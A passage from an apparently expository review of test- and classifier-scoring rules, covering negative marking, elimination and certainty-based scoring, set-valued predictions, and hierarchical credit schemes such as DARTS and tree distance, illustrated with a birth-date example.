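In *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias*, Bond, Bodger and colleagues (2013) tested Coombs's more generous version. They had 176 life science students answer the same 25 questions on two sheets, one for a single answer (+4 or −1) and one for elimination (+1 or −4). Elimination raised the average from 44.0% to 48.3% among first-years and from 34.6% to 38.0% among second-years, but higher marks alone don't show that the test measured knowledge better. Many of the students had not revised for this voluntary practice test, so there was plenty of partial knowledge to reward.

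The broadest comparison is an older study, *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, in which Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997) applied seven methods to tests in four subject areas, with a different group of examinees for each method. Examinees used the methods' special features much more than the researchers had expected. More able examinees were better judges of what they knew, so they stood to benefit more. No method was best in all four subjects. According to Bond and colleagues' summary, elimination gave higher scores than negative marking in general knowledge and mathematical reasoning, the same scores in figural reasoning, and lower scores in general reasoning.

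Evidence on measurement quality is strongest for certainty-based marking. *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* (Gardner-Medwin, 2006) covers 17 medical examinations, each with 250 to 300 true-or-false questions and more than 300 students. A standard index of reliability, which indicates how consistently the questions rank the students, was 92.4% for the certainty-based scores and 88.7% for the number of right answers. A stable trait such as boldness could also produce consistent scores, but certainty-based scores on half of the questions predicted the number of right answers on the other half better than the number of right answers on the first half did (a correlation of 0.829 against 0.814). The gain is small, but scores that mostly reflected personality would not produce it. However, these students had practiced extensively, and Gardner-Medwin also invented the scheme.

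In *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items*, Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys likewise found that having people assign a probability to each option gave more reliable scores than right-or-wrong grading, with vocabulary questions and in an experiment that controlled how much partial information people had. In *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019) used certainty-based marking in practice tests and found that students liked the course more but scored no better in the final examination.

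### Risk attitude and understanding of the rule

A student who leaves a question blank out of caution loses points that a bolder student with the same knowledge would earn. In 1975 the psychometrician Frederic Lord gave a statistical justification for negative marking. *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* explains that this justification holds only if people omit just the questions on which they would otherwise guess at random. Cautious students break this condition because they also omit questions on which they would do better than chance.

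The evidence is mixed on whether women lose more than men, as critics often expect because many studies find women more averse to risk. In the Leuven gynecology examinations, women left about 8.5 of 80 questions blank under negative marking, and men left about 7. Under elimination, women left slightly fewer blank than men. The pediatrics examinations showed no such gap. Bond and colleagues found no significant gender difference in scores under either rule, and Gardner-Medwin found none in how often 190 women and 141 men were right at each certainty level. Vanderoost and colleagues cite a study of Finnish university entrance examinations in which women hurt their chances of admission by skipping too many questions.

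Defenders of penalties have two replies. Espinosa and Gardeazabal, whose work Vanderoost and colleagues summarize, accept that negative marking disadvantages risk-averse students, but found that this mainly affects those who know little. They judged the reduction in measurement error worth the bias and recommended a larger penalty. Gardner-Medwin answers that misjudging one's own reliability is a real weakness, especially in a doctor, and that practice with feedback corrects it. Practice did not remove the problem entirely. On 18% of papers, students lost more than 2% of their score through excessive caution, compared with 3% of papers for overconfidence, and Gardner-Medwin raised the affected scores to compensate.

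Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, reached the opposite conclusion and endorsed counting right answers without a penalty. Everyone then has a reason to answer every question, so the score depends less on motivation or skill at judging uncertainty. A recent simulation suggests that omitting the penalty does little harm. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, compared penalties of 0, 1/4 and 1 on five-option questions. If everyone answers every question and the examiner adjusts the pass mark to each rule, the same people pass under all three, so a penalty can improve the decisions only by changing how people answer.

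*Test item response time and the response likelihood* notes that test-takers also seem to prefer a reward for leaving a question blank to a penalty for errors. The two can set the same threshold for answering, but Zong and colleagues' language models responded to them differently too.

Models have more trouble than students with some of these formats. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) reports trials of 31 models on 1,000 four-option questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Under Coombs's rule, 30 of the 31 scored lower than under negative marking, whereas students in Bond and colleagues' trial gained from the same change. Command R7B, a small model, fell from 0.51 to 0.08, and even GPT-5 fell from 0.92 to 0.87. Any of the models could have roughly matched its earlier score by crossing out every option except its favorite, so the loss reflects difficulty with the format more than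 missing knowledge.

### From printed options to free text

The penalty of 1/(n − 1) has no basis when there are no printed options. If n is the number of days in the 1,000-year window used earlier, the penalty for a wrong birth date is about 0.000003 points, which is too small to deter guessing. A free-text grader has to base the penalty on the harm an error does. That harm also weakens Budescu and Bar-Hillel's case for dropping penalties, because a chatbot's guess may mislead the person who asked, while a guess in an examination only adds noise to a mark.

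Coombs's elimination rule can also be applied to answers given without printed options, because the answer "1879" in effect crosses out every day outside that year. The expected score is then approximately the probability of being right minus the share of the window left open. For the beliefs in the birth date example, the day scores 0.50, the year 0.80, the decade 0.94 and the century 0.89. The decade is a sensible choice, but the rule counts every excluded day equally. Going from the year to the day excludes only another 0.1% of the window, so it raises the expected score only if it lowers the chance of being right by less than 0.1 percentage points. Someone who is 98% sure of the day and 98.4% sure of the year would therefore have a higher expected score by giving only the year. This problem is hard to see with printed options because examiners choose a few plausible alternatives, and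 excluding each of them takes some knowledge.

Certainty-based marking needs no list of options. For questions with multiple-choice, numeric or text answers, Gardner-Medwin tried milder penalties of 0, −1 and −4, which move the thresholds to 50% and 75%. Over 10,000 answers, mostly to multiple-choice questions, suggested that inexperienced users' choices fitted the original thresholds better. But the marks depend on confidence in an answer and not on its detail. If any true answer counts as correct, "the 1800s" at level 3 has an expected score of 9 × 0.99 − 6 = 2.91 under the original marks, while the exact day can reach only 0.50.

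## Credit for naming several candidates

A doctor who can't tell which of two diseases a patient has can still help by naming both, because nobody then has to test for the others. Machine-learning researchers call an answer that names several candidates a *set-valued prediction*, and it counts as correct if the truth is among them. Elimination scoring grades such answers in examinations. Researchers have developed other rules for classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one class from a fixed list.

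*Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives most of these rules a common form. A set of m candidates scores g(m) if it contains the correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, where g(m) is usually 1 for a single candidate and falls as m grows. If the probabilities of the listed candidates add up to P, the expected score is g(m) × P. Naming one more candidate raises P but lowers g(m), so the best answer depends on how fast g falls.

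### Discounted accuracy and the two doctors

*Discounted accuracy* sets g(m) to 1/m, so a pair containing the right answer earns half a point and a triple earns a third. The expected score is then P/m, the average probability of the listed candidates. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so no set beats the single most likely candidate, and a set ties with it only if every member is as likely as that candidate. The student in the previous section, who gave options A to D probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, would expect 0.50 from naming A and 0.40 from naming A and B. Arnold and Arnold's version of elimination scoring has the same property because it is discounted accuracy on another scale. With n options, their score is (nd − 1)/(n − 1), where d is the discounted accuracy score.

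Corani and Antonucci (2012), in *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, illustrate the drawback with two doctors who must say whether each patient is healthy or diseased. One doctor guesses at random, and the other always names both possibilities. Under discounted accuracy, both have an expected score of 1/2 per patient, but the first scores either 0 or 1 each time, while the second always scores 1/2. If the hospital earned money in proportion to the score, a risk-averse manager would prefer the second doctor, even though their expected scores are equal. In the rule's defense, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá derived it from a betting argument as the only score with certain basic properties for comparing single answers with sets.

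Risk aversion is a weak reason to change the rule for a test with many questions. Over 100 patients, the guessing doctor's average score has a standard deviation of only 0.05, so the manager would hardly notice the difference. A better reason is that a patient who hears "healthy or diseased" knows to ask someone else, while a confident guess hides the doctor's ignorance. Still, neither doctor provides any information about the patient, and a rule that favors the doctor who says "healthy or diseased" rewards a reply that anybody could give.

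### Paying more for a correct pair

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012) kept the scores of 1 for a correct single answer and 0 for a wrong answer, but raised the credit for a correct pair from 0.50 to somewhere between 0.65 and 0.80. For larger sets, they drew a curve through these points at each end of the range. If x is the discounted accuracy, the two rules are

0.65 rule: 1.6x − 0.6x²

0.80 rule: 2.2x − 1.2x²

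A correct triple, with x = 1/3, therefore earns 0.47 or 0.60. If the two most likely candidates have probabilities p₁ and p₂, naming both beats naming the first alone under the 0.65 rule when

0.65 × (p₁ + p₂) > p₁, or p₂/p₁ > 0.35/0.65 = 0.54

Under the 0.80 rule, the second candidate has to be only 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 times as likely as the first.

Del Coz, Díez and Bahamonde (2009) had earlier borrowed the *F-measure* from research on search engines, where it balances how many of the relevant documents a search finds against how many irrelevant ones it returns. When there is one true answer, the standard form, F1, gives a set of m candidates that includes it 2/(m + 1) points, which is 0.67 for a pair and 0.50 for a triple. A pair has a higher expected score than the best single guess when the second candidate is more than half as likely as the first. Corani and Antonucci note that F1 always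 lies between the 0.65 and 0.80 rules. The table applies all four rules to the student's beliefs.

| Options named | Probability that the right one is among them | Discounted accuracy | 0.65 rule | F1 | 0.80 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| All four | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

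One weakness, shown in the last row, is that listing every option earns up to 0.48 points even though it gives the grader no information. With only two options, a doctor who always names both would earn 0.65 or 0.80 points per patient. The rule is then equivalent to giving partial credit for abstaining, and a doctor should name a single diagnosis only when more than 65% or 80% sure, respectively.

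Adding a flat penalty for errors makes the weakness worse. If a set that omits the correct answer loses 3 points under the 0.65 rule, the student's expected score is −1.00 for A, −0.08 for A and B, 0.29 for A, B and C, and 0.36 for all four. The student then does best by listing every option, which gives no information, so a designer who adds a penalty also has to cut the credit for long lists.

Corani and Antonucci's experiments suggest that programs can name several classes when it is useful. The researchers had a classifier that combines several simple models return more than one class whenever the most likely class depended on how much weight each model got at the start. Averaged over 40 data sets, it did so in 6% of cases. A conventional version that always chose one class was right in 52% of those cases, compared with 83% of the rest. When the classifier returned several classes, the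 correct one was among them 90% of the time. It returned 2.3 classes on average in these cases, and the data sets averaged 3.6 classes. Returning several classes instead of one in these few cases raised the overall score by about 1% under the 0.65 rule and 2% under the 0.80 rule.

The choice between the two rules can also determine which classifier scores best. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (Corani and Mignatti, 2014) compared three classifiers that predicted where Alpine marmots dig their burrows and differed in how readily they gave both answers (burrow and no burrow). The classifier that gave a single answer most often scored best under the 0.65 rule, while the one that did so least often scored best under the 0.80 rule with about 60 or more training examples. Since there were only two possible answers, that classifier scored 0.80 points each time it made no prediction.

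### A fixed charge per candidate

A grader can instead award 1 point when the correct answer is on the list and deduct c points for each candidate named. Each candidate listed then adds p − c to the expected score, where p is that candidate's probability. The answerer should therefore list exactly the candidates whose probability exceeds c, and abstain if there are none. When c is 0.10, the student should name A, B and C, for an expected score of 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65. When c is 0.25, the student should name only A and B, and when c is 0.40, only A.

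Coombs's elimination rule is a special case, with a charge of 1/n and every score multiplied by n. For an answer with one candidate, the charge is also the confidence threshold, which causes trouble when the threshold is high. A grader who wants answerers to be at least 75% sure would set c to 0.75. But two candidates can't both have a probability above 0.50, so with that charge nobody should name a pair, even if they are certain that the answer is one of two equally likely candidates.

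Charges and size discounts also lead to different replies when someone has no idea of the answer. Suppose someone has to name a stranger's birthday and considers all 365 dates equally likely. Under the 0.65 rule, each extra date raises the expected score slightly, so the best reply is to name all 365, for an expected 0.0044 points instead of the 0.0027 for a single date. With a charge of even 0.01 per date, the best reply is "I don't know". Under a size discount, the best reply depends only on how probable the candidates are relative to one another, so it stays the same even when all of them are improbable.

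### Finding the best set

Ten candidates can form 1,023 sets, but 256 candidates can form more than 10⁷⁷, which is too many for a program to check. Mortier and colleagues prove that under a size discount, the program needs to check only one set of each size. All sets of the same size get the same credit when correct, so the best one contains the most likely candidates. The program therefore adds candidates one at a time, from most to least likely, and keeps the set with the highest expected score.

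The program can usually stop early as well. Mortier and colleagues show that once the expected score falls, it can't rise again, provided that each extra candidate increases 1/g(m) by at least as much as the one before. The 0.65 rule, the 0.80 rule and the F-measure all meet this condition. For the student's beliefs under F1, the program would compute 0.50, 0.53 and 0.48, then stop and return A and B.

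They tested the method on collections of images and texts, including Caltech-256, which has 256 image classes. The table gives average scores out of 100 under three rules. The last is a more generous F-measure, F5, which awards 0.96 for a correct pair and 0.87 for a correct set of five.

| Method on Caltech-256 | 0.65 rule | 0.80 rule | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely class only | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
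| Best set for the rule in the column | 81.9 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| Always the five most likely classes | 27.8 | 36.8 | 81.3 |

Under the 0.65 rule, choosing the best set scored hardly better than naming one class, and slightly worse on two other image collections. The gains were larger under rules that gave sets more credit. Always listing five classes scored badly under the first two rules because the classifier's first choice was usually right.

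The computed set is the best one only if the probabilities are accurate. On a collection with 3,485 protein classes, sets computed for the 0.80 rule scored 71.7 under that rule. A cruder method, which adds the most likely classes until their total probability passes a cutoff, scored 75.2. Mortier and colleagues had chosen the cutoff using separate data. Sets computed for F5, which tend to be larger, also did better under the 0.80 rule, scoring 73.7. The classifier was therefore probably overconfident and named too few candidates. Language models with unreliable confidence estimates would have the same problem.

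### Asking users how much imprecision they accept

These rules don't determine whether a correct pair should earn 0.65 points, 0.80 or some other amount. In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) propose finding out from the people who will use the answers. They work with a family of rules in which a correct pair earns (θ + 1)/4 points, with θ between 1 and 3. Setting θ to 1 gives discounted accuracy, and setting it to 3 gives a correct pair as many points as a correct single answer. The 0.65 and 0.80 rules correspond to θ = 1.6 and 2.2.

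Users could not give a useful value of θ if asked directly, so the procedure shows them a few examples answered by two classifiers, one of which names several candidates more often, and asks which classifier they prefer. It selects the examples so that the two would tie if θ were in the middle of the range that is still possible, which means each choice halves the range. For example, at θ = 2 a correct pair earns 0.75. A classifier that gives only single answers and gets 80% right then ties with one that gives 65% correct single answers and 20% correct pairs, since 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.80. A user who prefers the second classifier must have a θ above 2, and one who prefers the first must have a θ below 2.

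In tests on six data sets, each of five rounds needed between 4 and 12 examples, or 32 to 42 in total. That is manageable, but the users were simulated and always answered in line with a fixed θ. Real people may be less consistent, and their preferences may not match any value of θ. Every rule in this family gives a wrong list 0, whatever its length, but Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that some users might prefer a long wrong list to a short one, because the length is a sign that the classifier is unreliable.

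### Candidates that resemble each other

Counting candidates also ignores how they relate to one another. Lopes de Souza and colleagues suggest that, when the truth is a car, some users may prefer a list of three vehicles that includes the car to a shorter list of a car and an animal. A size discount always scores the shorter list higher.

*Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extends the size discount to give credit for near misses. It sorts the classes into groups, such as animals and vehicles. Each listed candidate contributes 1 if it is the true class, 0.25 if it is in the same group as the true class, and 0 otherwise. The rule multiplies the total by a discount for the length of the list. A program can still find the best set easily by sorting candidates by expected contribution instead of probability and adding them until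 the score falls.

In one of their examples, a classifier gave a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.39 for horse, 0.16 for ship and 0.15 for cat. With an ordinary size discount, it answered "horse or ship". With credit for near misses, the cat's expected contribution rose to 0.29, because most of the remaining probability was on other animals. The ship gained much less, so the answer became "horse or cat". At the setting used here, a correct pair earns 0.82 points if both labels are from one group and 0.66 if they are from different groups.

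Similarity can also matter for practical reasons. Tran and colleagues describe a drone that looks for diseased crops and calls in a specialist for the affected plant. Confusing two apple diseases does little harm if the same specialist treats both. However, the designer must define the groups of similar answers in advance, and the right groups depend on what the user will do with the answer.

### Lists in free text

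*Reliable Part-of-Speech Tagging of Historical Corpora through Set-Valued Prediction* (Heid, Wever and Hüllermeier, 2020) applies these ideas to language, though not to open-ended answers. Its program labels each word in old Middle Low German legal texts with one or more of over 90 word classes. In a phrase meaning "this is breach of peace", it labeled "is" as either an auxiliary verb or a linking verb. Human experts labeling a corpus in the same language agreed on only 92% of the words, so even a careful reader may sometimes be unable to narrow a pair to one label. Heid and colleagues found that allowing sets made the labels more reliable, especially for words that weren't in the training data.

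Under one rule, the credit falls to 0 when a reply lists every word class. This removes the reward for replies that rule nothing out, but it requires a complete list of possible answers, which free text doesn't have. Discounted accuracy, the 0.65 and 0.80 rules, the F-measure and per-candidate charges need only the number of candidates in the reply, so a grader who can recognize a list in ordinary prose could apply them to a reply such as "1878 or 1879".

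The derivations above assume that the candidates don't overlap. In the birth date example, the year has a probability of 0.80 and the decade 0.95. The reply "1879 or the 1870s" is right with probability 0.95, the same as "the 1870s" alone, because the decade includes the year. With a penalty of 0.10 per candidate, each candidate's probability exceeds the penalty, but adding the year to the decade lowers the expected score by 0.10. The answerer therefore can't decide about each candidate independently, and a program can't find the best set by sorting the candidates.

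A size discount fails more seriously when the candidates differ in size. It counts "the 1870s" as one candidate and "1878 or 1879" as two, although the pair covers only a fifth as many years. Under the 0.65 rule, the pair can earn at most 0.65 points, while the decade has an expected score of 0.95 and "the 1800s" has 0.99. The rule therefore favors vague answers again, like a rule that gives full credit to any true answer. An answerer can even earn 0.65 or 0.80 points every time by writing "1879 or some other year", which counts as two candidates and can't be wrong.

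Counting days instead of phrases leads to the opposite failure. A year then counts as 365 candidates, so a correct year earns only about 0.0044 points under the 0.65 rule. Someone who is 80% sure of the year and 5% sure of the day would expect 0.0035 points from naming the year and 0.05 from naming the day, so guessing the day gives them a higher expected score.

Coombs's rule applied to dates, as in the previous section, amounts to a small penalty for each day the answer covers, and it gives almost no reward for adding the day to a year. A larger penalty rewards detail more but penalizes coarse answers too heavily. For the beliefs in the birth date example, the year scores better than the decade only if the penalty is above 0.000046 points per day. At that rate, naming a century loses 1.67 points, more than a right answer can earn, so someone who knows only the century would score better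 by not answering.

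## Credit by level in a hierarchy of answers

A grader can assign a value to each level of the answer hierarchy, rather than counting candidates, and give a correct answer the value of its level. Computer vision researchers have studied this approach closely because classifying photographs raises the same problem. A program may be unable to identify a dog's breed but still classify it as a dog with near certainty.

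In this research, classes form a tree called a *hierarchy*. The *root* is a class that contains everything, such as "entity". Each class splits into narrower ones, down to the *leaves*, the most specific classes, such as "golden retriever". Any path from the root to a leaf is an answer ladder. Naming the root is always right but conveys nothing, so it amounts to abstaining.

### Accuracy targets and the DARTS algorithm

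In *Hedging Your Bets*, Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012) asked how a program could be as specific as possible while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. They count a label as correct if it is the true leaf or any class above it. A wrong label earns 0, and a correct one earns its *information gain*, which is the logarithm of the number of leaves in the hierarchy minus the logarithm of the number still possible given the label. Dividing this gain by its maximum gives the specificity scale used for dates. The designer sets an accuracy target, such as 90%, and the program tries to maximize its average reward while meeting it.

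Their method, Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search (DARTS), uses a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximizing one quantity while holding another at a required level. The program adds a number λ to the reward of every label, then picks the label with the highest value of

(reward + λ) × probability of being right

When λ is 0, the program maximizes its expected reward regardless of the accuracy target. As λ grows, differences in reward matter less and the probabilities matter more, until the program names the root for every image it is at all unsure about. Accuracy never falls as λ rises, so DARTS can find the right value by binary search, measuring accuracy at each step on images with known labels.

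The multiplier has the same effect as a flat penalty. Suppose a correct label earns its value v and any wrong label loses c points. A label with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p × v − (1 − p) × c = (v + c) × p − c

The final c is the same for every label, so the best label has the highest (v + c) × p. This is the DARTS rule with λ = c. Setting an accuracy target therefore sets a flat penalty indirectly, and DARTS computes the penalty needed to meet that target.

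If the most specific labels are worth 1 point and the target is 90%, the penalty never needs to be more than 9. At that penalty, a label beats the root only if its probability is above 9/(v + 9), which is at least 0.90, so every label the program gives is at least 90% likely to be right. A smaller penalty usually suffices, because the target applies to the average over all images and near-certain labels make up for doubtful ones. With a smaller penalty, the program may be much less than 90% sure of a particular label.

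Deng and colleagues prove that the search finds the best possible classifier if the program's probabilities vary smoothly from image to image. Otherwise, a small change in λ can switch many labels at once, and accuracy can jump past the target.

They tested DARTS on three parts of ImageNet, a large database of labeled photographs. On the part with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary classifier that always named a leaf was right 41.5% of the time. With λ at 0, DARTS was right 70.5% of the time and also conveyed slightly more correct information (0.423 of the maximum, against 0.415). With a 90% accuracy target, it named a leaf for 28% of the images, an intermediate class for 55% and the root for 17%. On the largest part, with 7,404 leaves, the shares were 19%, 64% and 17%. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2012, but the experiment shows that a program that often gets the leaf wrong can still give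 many useful answers at higher levels.

DARTS also helped with classes absent from training. When the researchers removed five classes, including German shepherd and ambulance, from both the training images and the hierarchy, the ordinary classifier got every picture of them wrong, but DARTS often named a correct broader class.

### Four rules for the birth date

A grader can assign credit to the levels of a ladder in several ways, which lead to very different replies. The table applies four rules to the birth date example, with the last rule shown at two confidence thresholds. Each reply's value is its specificity.

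| Reply | Probability of being right | Credit only | Flat penalty of 1 | Deepest match | Level by level, t = 0.75 | Level by level, t = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1879 | 0.50 | **0.50** | 0.00 | **0.72** | −0.03 | −0.18 |
| 1879 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.49 | **0.09** | 0.01 |
| the 1870s | 0.95 | 0.34 | **0.29** | 0.35 | 0.08 | **0.03** |
| the 1800s | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
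| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

**Credit only.** A true reply earns points equal to its specificity, and a false one earns 0. GRANOLA QA's informativeness score and DARTS with λ at 0 both work this way. The day has the highest expected score, and it would still be the best reply at any probability above 0.43. Because a false reply loses no points, someone who gives the century a probability of 0.60 and the decade 0.35, and has no idea of the year, maximizes their expected score by naming the decade, although it is probably wrong.

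**Flat penalty.** A true reply earns its specificity and a false one loses c points. Ellinger and Groh's score for dates and places is this rule with c = 1. The decade is now the best reply. More generally, a finer reply has a higher expected score than a coarser one when

probability that the finer reply is right, given that the coarser one is > (coarse value + c) / (fine value + c)

For the year and the decade, the right-hand side is 1.36/1.54 = 0.88. The answerer's probability for the year, given the decade, is 0.80/0.95 = 0.84, so adding the year lowers the expected score. A larger penalty brings the right-hand side closer to 1. For these beliefs, the best answer is the day when c is below 0.23, the year when c is between 0.23 and 0.60, the decade when it is between 0.60 and 4.1, and the century when it is between 4.1 and about 18. Above that, the answerer should abstain.

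The flat penalty passes both tests that change the probability of the day. With a penalty of 1, the decade remains the best answer when that probability falls to 0.05, and the day becomes the best answer when it rises to 0.98. But the confidence needed to justify an answer varies oddly from level to level. Raising the answerer's confidence in the day from 50% to 65% would make the day the best answer, but raising their confidence in the year to 83%, with the day still at 50%, would leave the decade as the best answer. The day needs less confidence because it adds much more specificity than the year does.

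Even when the answerer's knowledge stays the same, the best reply also depends on the starting window for specificity. With a penalty of 0.8, the best reply is the decade if the window is 1,000 years and the year if the window is 100 years.

**Deepest match.** The grader gives credit for the finest level at which the reply is correct and ignores any wrong detail beyond it. "15 March 1879" earns 0.54, the same as "1879". Adding a day to the year can raise the score but can't lower it, so the finest guess is never worse than a coarser reply. Naming a day with only a 0.05 probability of being correct has an expected score of 0.52, compared with 0.49 for the year alone.

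This rule is known as *information recall*. Valmadre (2022), in *Hierarchical classification at multiple operating points*, pairs it with *information precision*, which divides the correct information in a reply by all the information the reply asserts. Precision has the opposite fault of favoring the vaguest reply. In the example, its expected value is 0.99 for the century and 0.72 for the day. Valmadre therefore advises against using either kind of measure without the other.

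**Level by level.** *Level-by-level scoring* treats each level as a separate bet. Someone who says "1879" also asserts the decade and the century, and so places three bets. Each level that the reply gets right gains w(1 − t) points and each level it gets wrong loses wt, where w is the weight of that level and t is the confidence threshold. If a level has probability p of being right, its expected contribution is

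p × w(1 − t) − (1 − p) × wt = w(p − t)

This is positive exactly when p is above t. Because confidence never rises as an answer gets more specific, the contributions are positive down to some level and negative below it. The best reply is therefore the most specific answer with a probability of at least t. In the example, that is the year at t = 0.75 and the decade at t = 0.90.

The weights affect how many points a reply earns but not which reply is best. The table uses the specificity that each level adds (0.18 each for the century, decade and year, and 0.46 for the day), but equal weights would lead to the same replies. A designer therefore needs to know only that a year is finer than a decade, not how much more informative it is. Changing the starting window changes the weights, so it can't change the best reply either.

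Level-by-level scoring also passes both tests. Lowering the probability of the day to 0.05 leaves the best reply unchanged at either threshold, and raising it to 0.98 makes the day the best reply.

This result holds on a branching hierarchy only if the threshold is at least 0.5. Two decades can't both have a probability above 0.5, so at most one path down the tree qualifies. If the threshold is 0.25 and the answerer gives 1868 a probability of 0.35 and 1879 a probability of 0.40, both years qualify, and the weights can affect which is the better reply.

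### Tree distance and adjustable thresholds

Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Convex Calibrated Surrogates for Hierarchical Classification*, proved a version of this result for *tree distance*, the length of the path through the hierarchy from the reply to the truth. If the truth is 14 March 1879, "the 1870s" is two steps away, one down to the year and one down to the day. "15 March 1879" is also two steps away, one up to the year and one down to the correct day. "3 July 1912" is eight steps away, because the path goes up to the root and then down to the correct day.

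They show that the reply with the smallest expected distance is the deepest class with a probability of at least one half, whatever the lengths of the steps. For example, a designer could make the step from year to day five times as long as the others without changing the best reply.

The root is four steps from the true day. Each level that a reply gets right moves it one step closer, and each level it gets wrong moves it one step further away. A right level therefore gains as much as a wrong one loses, as in level-by-level scoring with t = 0.50, and the length of each step is the weight of its level. For the beliefs in the example, the expected distance is 4 for abstaining, 3.02 for the century, 2.12 for the decade and 1.52 for both the year and the day. The year and the day tie because the probability of the day is exactly 0.50.

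Cao, Feng and An (2024), in *Consistent Hierarchical Classification with A Generalized Metric*, object that a threshold of one half is too weak for many tasks, because it only requires an answer to be more likely right than wrong. They subtract c, between 0 and 1, for every level that a reply names. A right level then gains 1 − c and a wrong one loses 1 + c, so the threshold becomes (1 + c)/2 and can be set anywhere from one half upwards. Setting c to 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.75, and setting it to 0.8 gives 0.90.

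Cao and colleagues also rewrite the whole loss as a sum of losses on yes-or-no questions, one for each class below the root. They can then train a classifier for the hierarchy with standard methods for yes-or-no problems. This formalizes the idea that each level is a separate bet.

A designer may also want to require more confidence at some levels than at others. *Bayes-optimal Hierarchical Classification over Asymmetric Tree-Distance Loss* (Mekala and Gupta, 2018), a student project report, allows one penalty for going a level too deep and another for stopping a level short. The confidence threshold for a level is the first penalty divided by the sum of the two. If the penalty for going too deep is three times the penalty for stopping short, the threshold is 3/4.

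Their simple rule for finding the best reply assumes that the thresholds start at one half or more and rise from coarse levels to fine ones. Otherwise, the rule can fail. In the birth date example, suppose the threshold is 0.85 for the year and 0.40 for the day. With the weights used earlier, naming the year lowers the expected score by 0.009, but adding the day raises it by 0.046. The answerer should then name the day, even though its confidence in the year is below the year's threshold.

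These results concern which answer to name. Tree distance works less well for grading stated probabilities. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026) show in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* that the usual version, the distance from the most likely class to the true class, is not a proper scoring rule.

### A wrong day in the right year

Under tree distance, the false reply "15 March 1879" scores the same as the true reply "the 1870s". Many graders would find this too lenient, since someone who copies the wrong date onto a form gains little from having the right year. A flat penalty instead deducts the same number of points whether a date is wrong by a day or a century.

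The leniency doesn't encourage guessing. An answerer who is sure of the year keeps the points for it whether or not they add a day, so only the points for the day are at stake. Adding the day raises their expected score only if its probability is above t. But the leniency can affect rankings when graders compare models by average score. With t = 0.50 and the specificity weights, a wrong day in the right year earns 0.04 points, more than "I don't know", so a model that often gives such dates could rank above one that abstains when it is unsure.

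A designer can keep false replies from scoring above zero by adjusting the weights, which don't affect the best reply. No false reply scores above zero if each level's weight is at least (1 − t)/t times the total weight of all the coarser levels. At t = 0.75, each weight has to be at least a third of that total, and the specificity weights already satisfy this. With those weights, a wrong day in the right year scores −0.21, and a date wrong at every level scores −0.75. At t = 0.50, each weight has to be at least as large as the total of the coarser ones, as with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4.

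Even then, a near miss always scores better than a date in the wrong century. Whether that is appropriate depends on how people use the answer. A date that is one day off does almost no harm to someone who wants to know in which period Einstein lived, but a filing deadline that is one day late can do as much harm as one that is a year late. If every false answer does equal harm, a flat penalty is more suitable, and the answerer in the example should give the decade.

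Combining the two rules means the designer has to decide how much each level is worth compared with the extra penalty for a false detail, a decision that level-by-level scoring had made unnecessary. Suppose a grader uses t = 0.75 and deducts a further 0.1 points from any reply that contains a false detail. With the specificity weights, the best reply changes from the year to the decade. If all the weights are five times as large, it changes back to the year.

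### Choosing a reply to suit the measure

Researchers often choose labels by one rule and grade them by another. For example, a program might name the most likely leaf when the grader measures tree distance. In *To Each Metric Its Decoding*, Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2025) studied how much this mismatch worsens results and how a program can find the best answer for a given measure.

A scoring measure is called hierarchically reasonable if it meets two conditions. When an answer is wrong, the class just above it in the hierarchy must score better. When both are right, the answer must score better than the class. If the truth is a guitar, "musical instrument" should beat both "piano" and "object". Deepest-match scoring breaks the first condition because it doesn't penalize wrong detail. A flat penalty breaks it when the broader class is also wrong, because both answers lose the same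 amount.

For measures that meet the conditions, Plaud and colleagues derive two probability limits for each class. A class can't be the best answer if its probability is below the lower limit, and if its probability is above the upper limit, the next class up in the hierarchy is ruled out. For tree distance, both limits are one half. Other measures leave a gap between the limits, so the program has to compare the few classes that remain. On the hierarchies they used, the method was about 60 times faster than checking every class.

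They also find the best replies for *hierarchical F-scores*, which compare the full ladder of the reply with that of the truth. Precision is the share of the reply's levels that are right, and recall is the share of the true levels that the reply includes. Raising the parameter β gives recall more weight relative to precision. For the birth date beliefs, counting the root as a level, the day scores 0.85 and the year 0.83 when β is 1. When β is 0.5, the year scores 0.89 and the day still 0.85. Like t, β controls how much detail the answerer should give, but it doesn't correspond to any fixed level of confidence. When β is 1, naming only the root also earns 0.33 out of 1, even though it conveys nothing.

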